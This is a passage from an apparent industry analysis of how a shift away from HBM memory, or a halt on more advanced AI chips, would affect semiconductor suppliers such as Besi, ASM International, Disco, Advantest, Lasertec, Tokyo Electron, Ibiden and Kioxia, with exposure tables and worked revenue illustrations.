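The most advanced machines from BE Semiconductor (Besi) do hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly without solder. Most HBM makers still use solder, and they buy much of their bonding equipment from other companies, such as South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor. Besi's exposure to HBM therefore lies largely in orders it hopes to receive for taller stacks, in which solder takes up too much height.

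A shift to SRAM might help Besi. AMD already sells processors with an extra SRAM die bonded to the logic, and a decode chip could use the same technique. SK Hynix's plan to put DRAM directly on top of a GPU would also need very dense connections. But the decode chip and the stacked GPU would both be new designs, and the MIRI draft's limits on chip research could delay or stop them.

ASM International specialises in atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time. Its tools matter most in leading-edge logic, particularly at 2 nanometres, where the transistor's more complicated shape requires more of these films. ASM would lose little if buyers dropped HBM but kept buying advanced logic. It would lose more if buyers stayed at 5 nanometres, because TSMC would have less reason to equip new 2-nanometre lines.

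Besi usually groups its sales by broad markets such as computing and mobile devices, and ASM International mainly separates equipment from parts and service. Neither company's categories isolate HBM or AI accelerators, so an outsider cannot calculate from them what either would lose if HBM orders fell by a quarter.

### Where the Japanese firms stand

The same problem applies to most Japanese suppliers. The exposure ratings in the table are judgements based on what each company makes, because the standard sales categories do not show what share of sales comes from HBM or AI packaging.

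| Company | Relevant products | Exposure to HBM and AI packaging | Standard sales categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | Grinders, dicing saws, wheels and blades | High | Type of machine, and consumables |
| Advantest | Chip testers | High | Memory testers and logic testers |
| Ibiden | Package substrates | High for packaging, indirect for HBM | Electronics as a whole |
| Tokyo Electron | Coating, etching, deposition and cleaning tools | Moderate | DRAM, flash and logic |
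| Lasertec | Inspection tools for EUV masks | Low | Semiconductor equipment as a whole |
| Ajinomoto | Insulating film for substrates | High for the film, low for the company | Electronic materials within a wider segment |
| JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Photoresist | Low to moderate | JSR left the stock market in 2024; Tokyo Ohka Kogyo reports by type of material |
| Kioxia | Flash memory | None for HBM, a possible gainer | Data-centre and PC storage, phones and other devices |

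**Disco** depends on how many dies memory makers stack, which can fall even when total HBM capacity does not. If buyers switched from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer stacks with a third more memory in each die, they would need 12.5% more stacks for the same total capacity, but 25% fewer dies. Memory makers would then have fewer dies to thin, cut and bond, so Disco might sell fewer grinding wheels. Its machines also process almost every other kind of chip, and customers have to keep replacing wheels and blades, so its sales would not depend only on new factories.

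**Advantest** gains more from complexity than from any one kind of memory. A single faulty HBM stack can ruin a package that contains thousands of dollars of good parts. If each stack has a 1% chance of an undetected fault, 5.9% of packages with six stacks will fail, and 7.7% of packages with eight, so thorough testing becomes more valuable as chips use more HBM. An SRAM design puts less money at risk in each package, and Advantest would lose memory-tester sales. But it could gain logic-tester sales, because operators would need many more logic dies and each would have to be tested.

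**Lasertec** sells to companies that make and use EUV masks. Demand for masks depends more on the number of chip designs than on the number of wafers. Five custom chip designs at 3 nanometres need about 100 EUV masks in total, while one GPU design needs about 20, even if the total number of wafers is the same. A shift from GPUs to custom chips would therefore help Lasertec, but it would lose business if designs stayed in production for years or if a halt restricted new ones.

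A strict halt on better AI chips could also delay longer-term plans in lithography, which would affect Lasertec as well as ASML. TSMC and ASML are leading a group that aims to introduce 12-inch masks in the first half of the 2030s, which would require new equipment throughout the mask industry. Samsung plans to use High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type of machine, in mass production from 2028, and TSMC plans to do so from around 2030.

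**Tokyo Electron** makes the tools that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern after exposure. Makers of logic, DRAM and flash all use these tools, so the company would lose from fewer HBM wafers but gain from extra SRAM dies. Demand for its etching tools would also rise if operators bought more flash. It is probably the large Japanese equipment maker best protected against a change in mix, though a fall in total investment would hurt it badly.

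### Substrates, film and wafers

Ibiden and Ajinomoto would keep some business even where TSMC lost packaging work, because chips that do not need CoWoS packaging still sit on a substrate, usually with Ajinomoto's insulating film between its layers of wiring. If a buyer replaced one GPU on a substrate 70 millimetres square with two custom chips, each on a substrate 50 millimetres square, the total substrate area would rise slightly, from 49 to 50 square centimetres. Ibiden might still earn less, because simpler chips can use substrates with fewer layers, and suppliers of those substrates face more competition.

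Ajinomoto is best known as a food company, and its seasonings and frozen meals would still bring in revenue if film sales fell. Ibiden depends much more on electronics and has been investing in capacity for large AI packages. A shift to smaller packages would leave it with expensive production lines that few other customers need.

A move away from HBM could substantially reduce sales for silicon wafer suppliers such as Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco. On the assumptions in the EUV estimate above, a B200's memory uses about 0.15 of a wafer and its two logic dies about 0.05, so removing the HBM would eliminate about three quarters of the silicon in the package. The suppliers could recover most of those sales if DRAM makers used the freed capacity for conventional memory, since DDR5 and HBM start from similar wafers.

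Photoresist sales depend on the number of exposures. JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo would gain from a shift to EUV-heavy logic and lose from a shift to older nodes, where EUV photoresist has little or no use. A pause in factory expansion would hurt them less than it would hurt machine makers, because factories would keep using photoresist on every wafer.

### Kioxia could gain from flash

Kioxia makes flash but no DRAM, so it has no HBM sales to lose. Operators already store old conversations in flash, and high-bandwidth flash could put much more storage beside each processor. SanDisk is developing that technology with SK Hynix, but Kioxia could benefit from investment in it because Kioxia and SanDisk share factories in Japan.

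The quantities would be modest at first. Eight high-bandwidth flash stacks would add about 4 terabytes to each GPU. If all of the 5.9 million AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 had these stacks, they would use 24 exabytes (24 billion gigabytes) of flash. That is 2.4% of world output, if the world produces about 1,000 exabytes a year. The share of wafers could be closer to 7%, because flash that must survive frequent rewriting usually stores one bit per cell, while ordinary flash often stores three.

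Stored conversations might add a similar amount. At 70 kilobytes per token, a billion saved conversations of 100,000 tokens would take up 7 exabytes. With Llama 3.1 405B's larger cache, they would take up about 52 exabytes. Operators would delete many of these caches within hours, and they could recompute a cache whenever that cost less than storing it. A halt would also reduce orders for new servers, which contain ordinary flash drives. Kioxia would gain overall only if flash per server rose by more than server orders fell.

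### Tools that can do other work

Scanners, coating tools and most deposition and etching tools in an HBM factory can also make conventional DRAM. Testers usually need new software and fixtures for the switch, and grinders can thin other wafers. The equipment that bonds DRAM dies into stacks has far fewer uses. The tools that temporarily attach thin wafers to a stiff carrier also have far fewer uses, although makers of image sensors and stacked logic use similar ones.

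That flexibility protects the chipmaker but can hurt the company that sold the tool. In the earlier illustration, a 25% fall in HBM orders would free 6.25 of every 100 wafers a DRAM maker processes for conventional memory, which already uses 75. If demand for conventional memory is growing by 15%, or 11.25 wafers, the freed tools would cover more than half of that growth, and the company would order fewer new scanners. A stacking machine in the same factory would sit idle, so it wouldn't reduce sales of new machines in other markets, but its maker would have no other large market to sell to.

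ASML also has a small packaging business. TipRanks quotes ASML describing the XT:260 scanner as its first product for advanced packaging. The XT:260 prints relatively coarse wiring, so a fall in demand for large packages would affect it, but ASML's EUV machine sales are much more important.

### A specialist and a diversified firm

The effect on an equipment maker would depend heavily on its range of products. In a hypothetical example, a specialist earns 60% of its revenue from HBM stacking tools and a diversified firm earns 5%. Buyers shift towards SRAM chips, which leaves HBM orders 25% below plan and leads logic makers to buy 10% more tools to produce the extra SRAM dies.

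HBM capacity had been due to grow by 50%, so orders for stacking tools fall by 75%, as in the first example. The tools that make DRAM wafers are also used for conventional memory, which grows by 20% as planned. The DRAM maker had intended to expand from 100 wafers to 127.5 and now needs only 118.1, so its orders for those tools fall by 34%.

| | Change in sales | Specialist's share of revenue | Diversified firm's share of revenue |
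|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacking tools | −75% | 60% | 5% |
| DRAM wafer tools | −34% | 0% | 25% |
| Logic tools | +10% | 10% | 40% |
| Service and parts | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| **Total revenue** | | **−44%** | **−8%** |

The specialist loses more than five times as large a share of its revenue as the diversified firm. Most of the diversified firm's loss comes from DRAM wafer tools, which it might not count as part of its HBM business. If it told investors that HBM stacking supplied 5% of its revenue, the figure would be accurate but would understate its exposure.

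No real company matches either example exactly. Disco is closer to the specialist in its range of machines, but it sells to many more kinds of customer. Tokyo Electron is close to the diversified firm. Makers of HBM bonding equipment fit the specialist example best, and several of the most important are South Korean.
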